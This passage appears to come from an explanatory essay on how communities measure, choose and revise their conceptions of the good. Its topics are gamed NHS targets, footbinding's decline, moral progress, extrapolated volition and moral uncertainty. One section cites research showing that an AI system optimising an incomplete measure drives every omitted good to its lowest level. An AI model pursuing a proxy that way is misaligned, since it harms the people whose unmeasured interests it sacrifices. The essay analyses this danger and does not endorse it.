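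B's payment has to leave the group. If A got a share of it, A could slightly overstate the clinic's value, so that the school still won but B paid more. The town therefore has to give up some of the money to keep people honest.

The method also fails if people collude. If A and C both add 100 to what they say the clinic is worth, the clinic wins, and neither pays anything because it would have won without either one's report. A ends up with 5 instead of 4, and C with 2 instead of 1. Even without collusion, measuring values in dollars gives rich residents more influence than poor ones with the same needs.

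### High scores and luck

Many groups rely on measures to judge whether a plan is working. A measure can be misleading even when nobody tries to manipulate it. Suppose the council scores many possible projects, and each score is the project's true value plus an error. If value and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the expected value of a project with score S is

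S × (variance of value) / (variance of value + variance of error)

If value and error vary equally, a project's expected value is half its score, so a project that scores 4 has an expected value of 2. A high score usually reflects both a good project and an error that raised the score.

The project with the highest score is still the best choice if all the scores are equally reliable. But a project that scores 3 on a measure without error would be better than one that scores 4 on this measure. The council can correct for the error by lowering its expectations, or reduce it by measuring again. If two independent scores for the same project average 4, its expected value rises to about 2.7.

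Gaming is different because the error grows when people have a reason to increase it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Around the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related idea, now called Campbell's law: the more a number matters for decisions about society, the more people will be tempted to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was police who improved their record of solved crimes by offering burglars leniency if they confessed to other burglaries.

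Gaming will keep misleading a council that treats it as ordinary error. Halving every score does not help if only some project managers have inflated theirs, and a second measurement does not help if the same managers supply it.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

In the early 2000s, the government judged English hospitals largely by whether they met targets, many of them for waiting times. It published the results as star ratings, and managers of hospitals that did badly could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this as combining targets with "an element of terror". Bevan and Hood argue that the system depended on assuming that what was measured could stand for the whole of performance, and that gaming the targets didn't matter.

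The share of patients who stayed in emergency departments for more than four hours fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent between April and June 2004, according to the National Audit Office. Wales had similar goals and funding to England but put less pressure on its managers. By 2002, waits for hospital treatment had fallen in England and risen in Wales, according to LSE, where Gwyn Bevan did this research.

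Some of the reported improvement was not real, and some of it harmed other patients. Emergency departments left patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when patients came in. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that about a third of the services had altered recorded times. Staff at Bristol Eye Hospital met a target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, at least 25 people lost their sight as a result.

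Family doctors also had a target, which was to offer every patient an appointment within two working days. *Performance targets*, which summarises research on gaming, reports that by 2005 many had stopped letting patients book further ahead, even for the following week. Managers can also hold back improvements so that the government does not set them a harder target next year.

In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood point out that a report of success can have four explanations. Performance may be good everywhere, or good where it is measured and bad elsewhere. A hospital may have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or missed the target and hidden the fact.

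The targets may have done more good than harm despite the gaming. In 2010, Carol Propper and colleagues compared parts of the United Kingdom and found that the targets had shortened waits without any apparent decline in other aspects of care. Their measures could have missed harm like that in Bristol, but long waits also harm patients. The evidence supports keeping some targets and checking more carefully whether they are met, for example by asking patients how long they waited and inspecting records without warning.

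### Measures that leave something out

A measure that leaves out something important can also do damage, even if nobody reports falsely. Suppose the clinic's staff have 10 hours a day to divide between appointments, which the council counts, and visits to housebound patients, which it does not. The benefit to residents is the square root of the hours spent on appointments plus the square root of the hours spent on visits.

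| Hours of appointments (the council's measure) | Hours of visits | Benefit to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the clinic starts with 2 hours of appointments, the target helps residents at first. Beyond 5 hours of appointments, each additional hour raises the measure but leaves residents worse off, until they are eventually worse off than they were without the target.

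*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. The paper is about AI systems, but the mathematics applies to anyone who pursues a fixed measure. The proof assumes that several goods matter, that more of each is always better, that limited resources force trade-offs between them, and that the measure depends on only some of them. If pursuit of the measure settles at a final state, every omitted good ends up at its lowest possible level, because any resources still used for it could raise the measure instead.

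This is not always bad. If an hour were worth the same wherever the clinic spent it, the benefit would stay at 10 in every row of the table. The second result gives the exact condition for serious harm. The condition is that, for every level of welfare u, the possible combinations of goods that give welfare of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing things too much in any direction is either impossible or makes welfare fall below u. If the condition holds, pursuing any incomplete measure to the limit brings welfare below u, as long as some omitted good can fall far enough. If it does not hold, this guarantee fails for some incomplete measure.

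The theorem assumes that whoever pursues the measure cares about nothing else and never stops. Doctors usually care about their patients too, and may keep up home visits that nobody counts. The theorem better describes an organisation that rewards and promotes people only for their numbers, because it will gradually pass over those who care about other things.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. The first is to forbid any change to the omitted goods. The clinic would then have to keep its 8 hours of visits and could improve appointments only by using its time better. This prevents the damage, but only if the council knows which goods it omitted.

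The second remedy is to keep changing the measure. At each review, the council bases it on the goods that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use. If the clinic spends 2 hours on appointments and 8 on visits, one more hour of appointments would add about 0.32 to welfare and one more hour of visits about 0.17, so the council should reward appointments. It should stop once the clinic spends 5 hours on each. Welfare is certain to rise if the clinic wastes nothing and each step is small enough. The council can do this without a complete formula for welfare, but it has to judge which omitted goods have become more urgent and review the measure before the clinic shifts too far toward the rewarded ones.

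### The case against maximising

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can. In a 2022 essay, "EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous", Holden Karnofsky, who helped found the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that maximising anything means giving up everything else for its sake. This is dangerous unless you are sure you have picked the right thing, and nobody is that sure what is good. He thinks effective altruists mostly avoid the danger because in practice they are moderate, keep ordinary commitments such as honesty, and listen to people with other views.

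When people know that their goal is probably incomplete but cannot say how, the last few steps towards the maximum are the riskiest. In the table, moving from 8 hours of appointments to 10 raises the measure by a quarter and lowers the benefit by about the same proportion. A maximiser can reply that honesty and friendship belong in the goal if they matter, so someone who gives them up has miscalculated by maximising the wrong thing. That is correct in theory, but it does not help people who cannot say what their goal leaves out.

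A stronger reply is that goals without a measure are neglected too. Long waits in English hospitals were common before anybody's job depended on them. If a council sets no targets, its staff still have to decide how to spend their time, and they may favour familiar work or whoever complains loudest. Housebound patients, who seldom come to meetings, could do badly then as well. In the table, residents would lose exactly as much if the clinic stayed at 2 hours of appointments, for fear of going too far, as they would if it went to 8.

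The council could instead set a target with a ceiling, such as 5 hours of appointments, and give no reward for going beyond it. A ceiling limits the damage from what the measure leaves out, but if the council sets it too low, it loses gains it could have had. A ceiling is therefore most useful when the council has reason to suspect that it has overlooked something important.

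## How conceptions of the good change, and when change is improvement

History supports a council's suspicion that it has overlooked something. Two centuries ago, few towns would have asked what women or labourers wanted from a new school. Later generations thought differently, and such changes can happen in several ways.

Sometimes people argue from premises their opponents already accept. For example, someone who thinks it wrong to make animals suffer for trivial reasons may conclude that she should stop buying meat from factory farms. In a 2020 study, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested this argument on about 1,300 university students. Some discussed the ethics of eating meat, and the others discussed charity. Afterwards, the share of campus food purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 percent in the first group and did not fall in the second.

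Meeting other people and hearing about their experiences can teach residents things that argument leaves out. In a 2016 experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, canvassers in Miami spent about ten minutes with each voter, talking about transgender people and about times when the voter had felt judged. Prejudice fell, and the effect was still measurable three months later.

Interests and technology also affect what people think is good. When a town's factories need women workers, its residents have a reason to stop believing that women belong at home. People may also keep a custom because they would lose respect by dropping it, and give it up once keeping it brings shame. A town's views can also change without anyone changing their mind, as older residents die and younger ones with different views replace them.

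### The end of footbinding

Several of these processes usually operate at once, which makes them hard to tell apart, but researchers have tried to do so for footbinding in China. From the age of about six, girls had their toes bent under and their feet wrapped tightly to keep them small. This was extremely painful for years and left many women barely able to walk. The custom lasted about a thousand years, then ended within a generation or two. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, cites figures for Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, where footbinding fell from 99 percent in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919.

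New moral arguments do not explain this. China's Manchu rulers tried and failed to abolish footbinding in the 1660s, and prominent scholars condemned it throughout the 19th century with no visible effect. Many parents thought the practice useless but bound their daughters' feet anyway so the girls could marry well.

Mackie explains footbinding as a convention that no family could safely abandon on its own. Suppose a good marriage is worth 10 units to a daughter, and her chance of one equals the share of families that would accept her. Families that practise footbinding accept only brides with bound feet. The other families have pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The table shows how well a daughter can expect to fare at different levels of harm from binding.

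| Share of other families that have pledged | Natural feet | Bound feet, harm of 4 | Bound feet, harm of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 100% | 10 | −4 | −8 |

Daughters do best if every family pledges against footbinding, but a family that stops alone ruins its daughter's prospects. If binding does a harm of 4, natural feet become the better choice once more than 30 percent of the other families have pledged. If parents learn that the harm is 8, the threshold drops to 10 percent. Persuasion alone would still not lead any family to stop, because when no others have pledged, binding is worth 2 and natural feet are worth 0. But fewer families would need to pledge for stopping to become the better choice.

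Campaigners used both methods. They explained the harm and pointed out that the rest of the world did not bind feet. In 1874 missionaries founded the first society whose members took the double pledge, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 grew to 300,000 members. In a later chapter, Mackie reports that villagers in Senegal invented a similar pledge against female genital cutting without knowing of his theory.

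The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah puts more weight on honour. As Kirkus Reviews summarises *The Honor Code* (2010), he argues that the case against footbinding was already well known and that changing ideas of honour gave it force. Kang Youwei, a leading reformer, told the emperor that nothing exposed the Chinese to more ridicule than footbinding. A Carnegie Council reviewer objects that Kang was worried about China's reputation, which is different from having a principled code and living up to it. In a magazine article quoted in *How does repugnance change over time?* (2010), Appiah also credits the organisations that the campaign created, whose members made public pledges.

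### Cotton, sugar and marriage

Other researchers think the campaigners get too much credit. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), which draws on interviews with 1,800 elderly women, Bossen and Gates argue that footbinding kept young girls sitting still to spin and weave, and that families stopped binding when factory goods made this work worthless. They give the same explanation for Tinghsien, where Mackie's figures come from.

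*Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, 2018) analysed surveys of about 7,500 women from inland, mostly rural areas. In Sichuan, girls who made goods for sale or wages had about 1.6 times the odds of having bound feet, after allowing for wealth, birth year and other factors. The estimate for 11 other provinces was similar but less certain. Having heard of a government ban as a girl made no difference to whether a woman's feet had been bound. This is only indirect evidence of the ban's effect, because parents made the decision and may have known things their daughters didn't. If binding made girls work harder, as the theory implies, those with bound feet should have spun more cotton a day, but they did not.

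Taiwan provides a better test of cause and effect. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) reports that the share of women there with bound feet fell from about 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920. Sugarcane was spreading at the time, and growing it took much more female labour than growing rice. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of land under cane raised the share of women who unbound their feet by 18.9 percentage points. Farmers might have planted cane where women were already more mobile, so the economists used railways built only to carry cane to isolate the crop's effect.

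Japan, which ruled Taiwan, also banned footbinding there in 1915. *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (Taiwan Insight, 2024) reports that about 63 percent of women with bound feet then had to unbind them. An island-wide ban cannot by itself explain why townships differed, but officials may have enforced it more strictly in some than in others.

The Taiwanese data support Mackie as well. The Hakka, an ethnic group whose women did not bind their feet, often married their Hoklo neighbours, whose women did. Hoklo women were less likely to have bound feet where more Hakka lived, as one would expect if parents were thinking about future husbands. In inland China, by contrast, earlier research found that binding made no significant difference to whether most women in the early 20th century married, or married into a richer family. This is weaker evidence against Mackie's theory than it may seem, because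 the custom was already in decline by then, and in his model the penalty for natural feet disappears as more families give up binding. Parents who had not noticed this change would have kept binding their daughters' feet to help them marry, even though it no longer helped.

These causes probably combined differently in different places. *How moral progress happens* (rosehadshar, 2022) points out that the first societies against footbinding appeared before much foreign yarn did, and that a largely written campaign could hardly have reached rural families directly when most of them could not read. It concludes that campaigners probably ended footbinding in cities years or even decades sooner, but that economic change would have ended it anyway. The claim about campaigners fits the evidence better than the claim about economic change. In the model, cheap factory cloth removes one reason for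 binding but not the marriage problem, so some families would still have needed a way to stop together.

### How often people change their minds

Footbinding ended too quickly to be explained by younger generations replacing older ones. Surveys suggest that this replacement matters more for ordinary opinions. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examined 183 questions that Americans had answered three times, two years apart. If people permanently change their views, their second answer should predict the third better than their first does. If their answers only fluctuate around a settled view, the first and second should predict the third equally well.

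One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all 257 had been wavering, about 129 would have given the new answer again in the third interview. 147 people did, so only about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, appeared to have made a lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey found no sign of lasting change on about 40 percent of the questions, and found it in at most 5 percent of people on the rest. Where age made a difference, lasting change was usually more common among the young.

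The method compares people with one another, so it would miss a shift that moved everyone equally in the same direction. Four years is also a short time to observe change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer studies that attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes part of the disagreement to researchers asking whether adults change instead of how much.

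Gay rights were an exception even in Kiley and Vaisey's data, which showed signs of lasting change on all six questions about them. In the same national survey, support for same-sex marriage rose from about 11 percent in 1988 to 68 percent in 2018. If 2 percent of adults die each year and support is 40 points higher among the young people who replace them, replacement adds 0.8 points a year, or 24 points in 30 years. That is less than half of the rise, so many people must have changed their minds.

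A country's values can also change without becoming more like those of other countries. Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) analysed World Values Survey answers from about 406,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and found that national values moved further apart. The gap grew most for values about tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while neighbouring countries became more alike. A growing gap does not show which countries' values are improving, and it could arise even if all of them were changing in the same direction at different speeds.

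Opinions can shift much faster when people deliberate. In September 2019, a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room brought a nationally representative sample of just over 500 registered voters to Texas to discuss five issues. A control group answered the same survey questions at home. Some of the largest shifts were on proposals popular with one party. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from about 80 to 40 percent. Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from about 60 to 20 percent.

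About a year later, participants still voted differently from the control group. James Fishkin and colleagues attributed this in 2024 to greater political engagement. People can stay more engaged and still return to their old opinion of a policy. They can also stop supporting a policy without changing their conception of the good. For example, a Democrat who turns against the bonds after learning that they would cost more than she thought may care as much about poor children as before.

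### What makes a change an improvement

People judge the past by the standards they hold now, so almost any history will look like progress towards those standards. Footbinding spread from the palace to the upper classes and then to ordinary families, until people were ashamed not to practise it. A family in 1700 could have seen this as growing refinement. A useful account of moral progress should therefore explain why the spread of footbinding made things worse and ending it was an improvement, without just appealing to what people believe today.

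Moral realists can describe progress as the discovery of moral truths. On this view, binding girls' feet was wrong even when people confidently approved of it, just as germs caused disease before anybody knew it. But we can check which age was mistaken only by using moral judgement, and people in each age use their own. The causes of the change are also a problem for realists. Cheap yarn and foreign ridicule could have ended a harmless custom just as easily, so their part in ending footbinding is no sign that people were responding to the truth.

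A realist can answer that people discovered footbinding was wrong long before they abandoned it. Critics had seen for centuries that it was cruel, and many parents apparently agreed. Around 1900 they gained the ability to act on that judgement. This reading is plausible, and it separates progress in belief from progress in conduct. If it is right, the end of footbinding is weak evidence that societies discover new moral truths.

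Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) explains moral progress without assuming that there are moral truths to discover. Kitcher thinks morality began as a way for small groups to deal with conflicts that arose because people responded too little to one another's needs. Moral progress, in his view, means solving such problems better, much as medicine can progress by curing diseases without approaching a perfect medicine. People can then recognise progress by looking at the problem they had.

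But footbinding solved problems too. It helped parents find husbands for their daughters, and it reassured rich men that their wives and concubines would be faithful. Kitcher can reply that it did so by ignoring the girls' pain, which is the kind of failure morality is meant to correct. Someone who thought a family's standing mattered more than a girl's comfort would not call this a failure. And even if Kitcher is right about morality's original purpose, people can ask whether it should still serve that purpose.

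In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell concentrate on one form of moral progress, the extension of moral concern to outsiders. They argue that people tend to become more inclusive when they are safe and prosperous, and to fall back on loyalty to their own group when they fear disease, attack or scarcity. This helps to explain some terrible reversals. Nazi propaganda, for example, portrayed Jews as parasites and carriers of disease.

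Footbinding does not fit this pattern. It spread while cities were growing and trade was thriving, and it ended amid military defeat and foreign intervention. Fan and Wu (2023), in *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, even find that better opportunities for men to rise in society, which most people would now welcome, encouraged footbinding. They argue that differences between potential husbands grew, so women had to compete harder for the best ones. The girls were not outsiders either, since mothers who loved them bound their feet.

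Inclusiveness is also an incomplete standard, because whether extending moral status is an improvement depends on who should have it. People who want to extend full moral status to human embryos see this as the next step after changes like the abolition of slavery, while their opponents see it as a mistake that would harm women.

The best reason to regard the end of footbinding as progress is that it was an improvement by standards the parents already held, since they wanted their daughters to be healthy and to marry well. Many wrongly believed that binding was good for health and fertility. The custom also led every family to harm its daughters for an advantage in marriage that disappeared once all families did it. By the same reasoning, the spread of footbinding was a loss, because it left ordinary families worse off by their own standards.

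The end of foot-binding also harmed some women. According to the Taipei Times (2019), the anthropologist John Shepherd found that women in Taiwan did not see the ban as a liberation and were mortified at what unbinding would do to their prestige and marriage prospects. Unbinding was also physically painful. These harms have to be weighed against the pain that later girls were spared.

The test works less well when a practice serves the people who control it. Slaveholders knew what they wanted and got it, so the abolition of slavery was not an improvement by their standards. To call abolition progress, we have to claim that the interests of enslaved people always mattered. Most people today are rightly confident of that, but their confidence rests on a moral judgement rather than a neutral measure of progress.

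### Wrongs that almost nobody recognises

The philosopher Evan Williams argues in "The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe" (2015) that our society is probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without realising it, because nearly every past society committed such wrongs and there are many different ways to go wrong.

The historical premise can stand even though it seems to rely on present standards, which the argument gives us reason to doubt. If we condemn slavery and an earlier society approved of it, at least one of us is badly mistaken. If they were, their society is another example supporting the premise, and if we are, Williams's conclusion follows. An anti-realist who thinks neither side can be mistaken will not be persuaded, but few people feel neutral about slavery.

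More people can read, vote and publish complaints than in the past, which is a reason to expect fewer unrecognised wrongs. It doesn't make it likely that there are none, and some groups still cannot complain. Modern societies can also do harm on a larger scale than earlier ones could. For example, they kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, which is an enormous wrong if animal suffering matters much.

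The other premise is about probability. To avoid every serious wrong, a society has to be right about animals, prisons, distant poverty, future generations and much else. Suppose there are 20 such questions and it has a 95 percent chance of avoiding serious wrong on each. If its errors are independent, its chance of avoiding serious wrong on all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, which leaves about a 64 percent chance of at least one. But moral errors often have a common source, such as indifference to people far away. If the errors always occurred together, the chance would be only 5 percent. The true figure depends on how closely the errors are linked and on whether 95 percent is too generous, and nobody can measure either.

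The historical argument is therefore the stronger of the two. It also gives some idea of where to look for wrongs that most people do not yet recognise. Slavery and footbinding both had critics long before most people listened to them, so today's unrecognised wrongs may have critics now. But most unpopular moral views are probably mistaken, and knowing that a society is likely to be wrong about something does not show which of its beliefs to give up.

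## Keeping conceptions of the good open to correction

A town that expects its view of the good to contain mistakes must still decide what to build this year. Philosophers have proposed several ways to improve such a view without knowing in advance where it is wrong.

### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

John Rawls described the best-known procedure for revising moral views in *A Theory of Justice*. A person starts with her considered judgements, the moral convictions she holds confidently when she is calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever she finds less convincing, and she continues until her principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, she also considers rival principles and the best arguments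 for them.

The method suits people who don't know which of their beliefs are wrong, because it leaves every belief open to revision. But the beliefs someone ends up with can depend on whether she considers conflicts one at a time or together. Suppose Vera believes that the town should always do whatever adds most to total well-being. She also believes that it should not demolish a family's home to save thousands of commuters a minute each, and that it should not jail an innocent man to calm a crowd. She finds the principle more convincing than either judgement alone, but she would sooner give up the principle than both judgements. If she considers the cases one at a time, she gives up both judgements. If she considers them together, she gives up the principle. Her remaining beliefs are consistent either way. She could guard against this effect by reconsidering the beliefs she has given up,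 provided she still finds them somewhat convincing.

The result also depends on the beliefs a person starts with. Critics such as Richard Brandt and Peter Singer objected that prejudices can be as consistent with each other as truths are. A family in 1700 that saw footbinding as a refinement could have found principles that supported it. Defenders answer that every method has to start from some beliefs, and that wide reflective equilibrium requires people to consider outsiders' arguments. They are right, but the result then depends on which outsiders a person listens to. Rawls left open whether everybody would reach the same equilibrium.

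### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed a more ambitious procedure as an aim for powerful AI systems. According to LessWrong's article of the same name, an AI would predict what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, had developed together for longer and were "more the people we wished we were". It would look for the desires on which people converge.

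This applies the idea of idealised desires to everyone at once. What the idealised people want may not suit the actual people, as with Vera and the evening classes. The conditions can also conflict, since people who knew more might no longer want to be the kind of people they now admire.

Somebody also has to choose the procedure. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, lists some of the choices: how to resolve inconsistencies, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simple theories, and how far from their present preferences people are willing to go. Yudkowsky suggested that humanity's extrapolated will might decide to change the procedure, which would allow some early mistakes to be corrected. But the first version still determines whose judgement counts in any revision, much as each electorate confirmed its own membership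 when the town voted on whether to include the villagers.

### The long reflection

People could instead do the reflecting themselves. Toby Ord and MacAskill have promoted the idea of a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats it as one example of an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks a society can seek abundance, peace and a low risk of disaster before it has settled on an ideal, just as people lost in the wilderness can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go.

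MacAskill also wants debates in which better arguments win over time. Whoever designs these debates needs some idea of what makes an argument better, so they again face the problem of choosing a procedure. The problem is less severe here because people who disagree about the conclusion can still agree that bribes and forged figures are bad ways to reach one.

While a group waits to decide, it goes without the benefits of acting. Suppose the right project would bring the town 10 units of well-being a year and the wrong one 6, and that any project must close 20 years from now. If the council chose now, it would have a 70 percent chance of picking the right one. Two years of debate would raise that to 90 percent.

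| Policy | Expected total over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Build now and keep the project | 20 × 8.8 = 176 |
| Debate for two years, then build | 18 × 9.6 = 172.8 |
| Build now, debate, then switch if necessary | 2 × 8.8 + 18 × 9.6 = 190.4 |

The third policy is best if the expected loss from switching is below 14.4 units. If switching is impossible and the project would last 200 years, waiting is better, by about 1,901 units to 1,760. Delay therefore makes most sense for choices that last a long time and are hard to reverse. But the totals don't show who is harmed by the delay, such as a resident who dies for lack of a clinic and so gains nothing from a wiser decision two years later.

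A long reflection for all humanity would also need a way to stop people from acting early. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that this would take something like a world government. Such a government could itself fix one conception of the good in place.

### When the choice changes the judge

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) explains why people's approval of a change afterwards is not enough to show that it was good. Some experiences teach people things they could not have known beforehand and also change what they care about. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted loves it and says that no human can understand what it is like. Her real-life example is having a child. Parents may be glad of their choice because having a child gave them new preferences, and people who stay childless may be equally glad of theirs.

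A group can face the same problem. Suppose the town could become a quiet religious community or a busy port, and 90 percent of its residents would later approve of whichever it became. Their approval would give the council no reason to prefer either. Approval is evidence that a choice was good only if the town would be less likely to approve of a bad one. Suppose a choice initially seemed equally likely to be good or bad, and the town had a 90 percent chance of approving a good choice and a 30 percent chance of approving a bad one. Approval would then raise the chance that the choice was good from 50 to 75 percent.

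Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which future rulers design their citizens to endorse the regime. Even universal approval would then be no evidence that the regime was good. By contrast, a woman who learns to read as an adult can point to gains her earlier self would have recognised, such as no longer signing contracts she doesn't understand. A council that relies on people's later approval should therefore ask what produced that approval and whether people who disapproved were free to say so.

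### Acting under moral uncertainty

The council has to act while it is still unsure which moral view is right. Suppose it must choose between a school canteen that serves cheap factory-farmed meat and a vegetarian one. It has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 0.7 that only people matter, in which case the meat canteen is better by 1 unit. It has a credence of 0.3 that animals matter too, in which case the vegetarian canteen is better by 5 units.

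The council picks X if it follows the more likely view, but Y if it maximises expected value, because X's expected advantage over Y is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8.

Following the more likely view ignores how much is at stake, and the result can depend on how the council counts views. If the council divides the first view into three versions, each with a credence of about 0.23, the second view becomes the most likely and the rule switches to Y, even though the council is as confident as before that X is better.

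Expected value avoids this, but it requires a unit on one view to be worth the same as a unit on the other. If a unit on the second view were worth less than about 0.47 of a unit on the first, X would win. Comparing units between moral theories is harder than comparing welfare between people, because theories have no shared biology or behaviour on which to base the comparison. One proposal is to give every theory the same distance between its best and worst options. If X and Y are the only options, this always favours the likelier view. If the council includes other decisions, the result depends on which ones. Expected value also lets an improbable view dominate if the stakes are enormous on that view. A view with a credence of 0.001 that favoured Y by 10,000 units would outweigh everything else in the example.

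In 2009, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a different approach, an imaginary parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to how likely it is thought to be correct, and the delegates bargain. To prevent the largest party from winning every vote, Bostrom suggested that delegates should act as if an option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes. Suppose the council must also choose between a playground and an animal shelter.

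| Decision | People-only view (70 delegates) | Animals-too view (30 delegates) |
|---|---|---|
| Canteen | meat is better by 1 | vegetarian is better by 5 |
| Other project | playground is better by 5 | shelter is better by 1 |

Without a deal, the first party expects to gain 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 and the second 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. If they agree on the vegetarian canteen and the playground, each gains 5 by its own standard. The parties don't need a common unit, because each compares only its own gains on the two decisions. Multiplying the second party's figures by ten would leave the deal just as attractive to both.

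The delegates in the parliament have nothing to trade if there is only one decision. If there are several, the bargain depends on which decisions are on the agenda and what happens if the delegates fail to agree. The council still has to set the rules for both.

### Whether a very good future is a narrow target

"No Easy Eutopia", another essay with Moorhouse in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), argues that most conceptions of the good would not lead to a very good future. These difficulties would matter less if most did. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They measure value using gambles, so a future meets this threshold if it is at least as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

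A society of 100 billion happy people who live as they choose, with no war and very little suffering, could still lose most of the value it might have had through a mistake its members never notice. It might mistreat conscious computer minds, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or have the wrong theory of well-being. Hedonists and desire theorists mostly agree about how to help people today, because health and money help people both feel pleasure and get what they want, but they would disagree sharply about how to design new kinds of minds.

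In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's models, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. The best 0.1 percent of futures score above 0.48, and only about 1.5 percent of futures reach half that score.

This result depends mostly on multiplying the factors. If value were their average instead, the best 0.1 percent of futures would score above 0.87, and more than half of all futures would reach half that score. Multiplying is reasonable when one failure can ruin everything else, as severe depression can ruin an otherwise fortunate life, but less so when one good can make up for the lack of another.

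Their definition of value also implies that many futures that seem wonderful, even if guaranteed, are worse than a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Many people will resist this. They concede that it is not intuitively obvious, and add that a gamble can be better without being right to take. Someone who thinks the guaranteed future is better has a reason to think that a wide range of futures would be near-best. They reply that most precise theories of value set a demanding standard for a near-best future. For example, if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society confined to our galaxy would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value possible.

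### Whether reflection would bring agreement

A narrow target would be less worrying if people could agree on where it is and aim for it, but Forethought doubts that they would. People already agree that health and wealth are valuable, but largely because these help with almost any goal. Some agreement also comes from pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move much further apart as they do more.

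Past moral progress is not much more reassuring. Many improvements happened because the victims of a wrong protested, but chickens and people who might never exist cannot protest.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect people to have trouble agreeing on what is good and acting on it, whether or not there are moral truths. If there are, people who reflect well may come to believe them, but may not act on them if the truths are too far from what they want. A man might suspect that years of reflection would persuade him to give the money for his partner's birthday present to strangers, and still buy the present. If there are no moral truths, nothing guarantees that different people will reach the same conclusions through reflection. Even two people who came to believe that only pleasure matters could disagree about which of countless possible experiences is best.

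The second half of this argument depends on the claim that the target is narrow. Disagreement about which experience is best would matter little if many different experiences were nearly as good. A town choosing between a clinic and a school needs far less agreement than a civilisation trying to make the best possible use of a galaxy.

### Trade and threats

People with different moral views may not need to agree fully if they can trade. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Annie can stop dropping litter in exchange for Bob starting to recycle. On a larger scale, people with ordinary moral views could keep the Milky Way, while a smaller group that wants as many happy lives as possible settles other galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Unlike pooling money for a shared moral cause, which requires overlapping values, trade works best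 when values differ. But if Annie and Bob each wanted to devote all resources to a different god, they would have little to offer each other.

Threats could spoil this. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. She can threaten to mistreat animals unless he gives her some of his resources. If harms count for 100 times as much as benefits of the same size, using 1 percent of all resources to carry out threats would more than cancel the good done by the other 99 percent. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people like Bob could lose most of what they have through extortion. Forethought says it has not examined the problem closely and is unsure whether a legal system that prevents such threats would be stable and acceptable to everyone.

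Trade also doesn't help a view that nobody with power holds, and a majority can ban something that only a minority values. Taking all this into account, MacAskill expects humanity, if it survives, to achieve 5 to 10 percent of the value it could, up from his earlier estimate of below 1 percent. Both figures are personal judgements, and the size of the change suggests that he has little to base them on.

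### Living with disagreement

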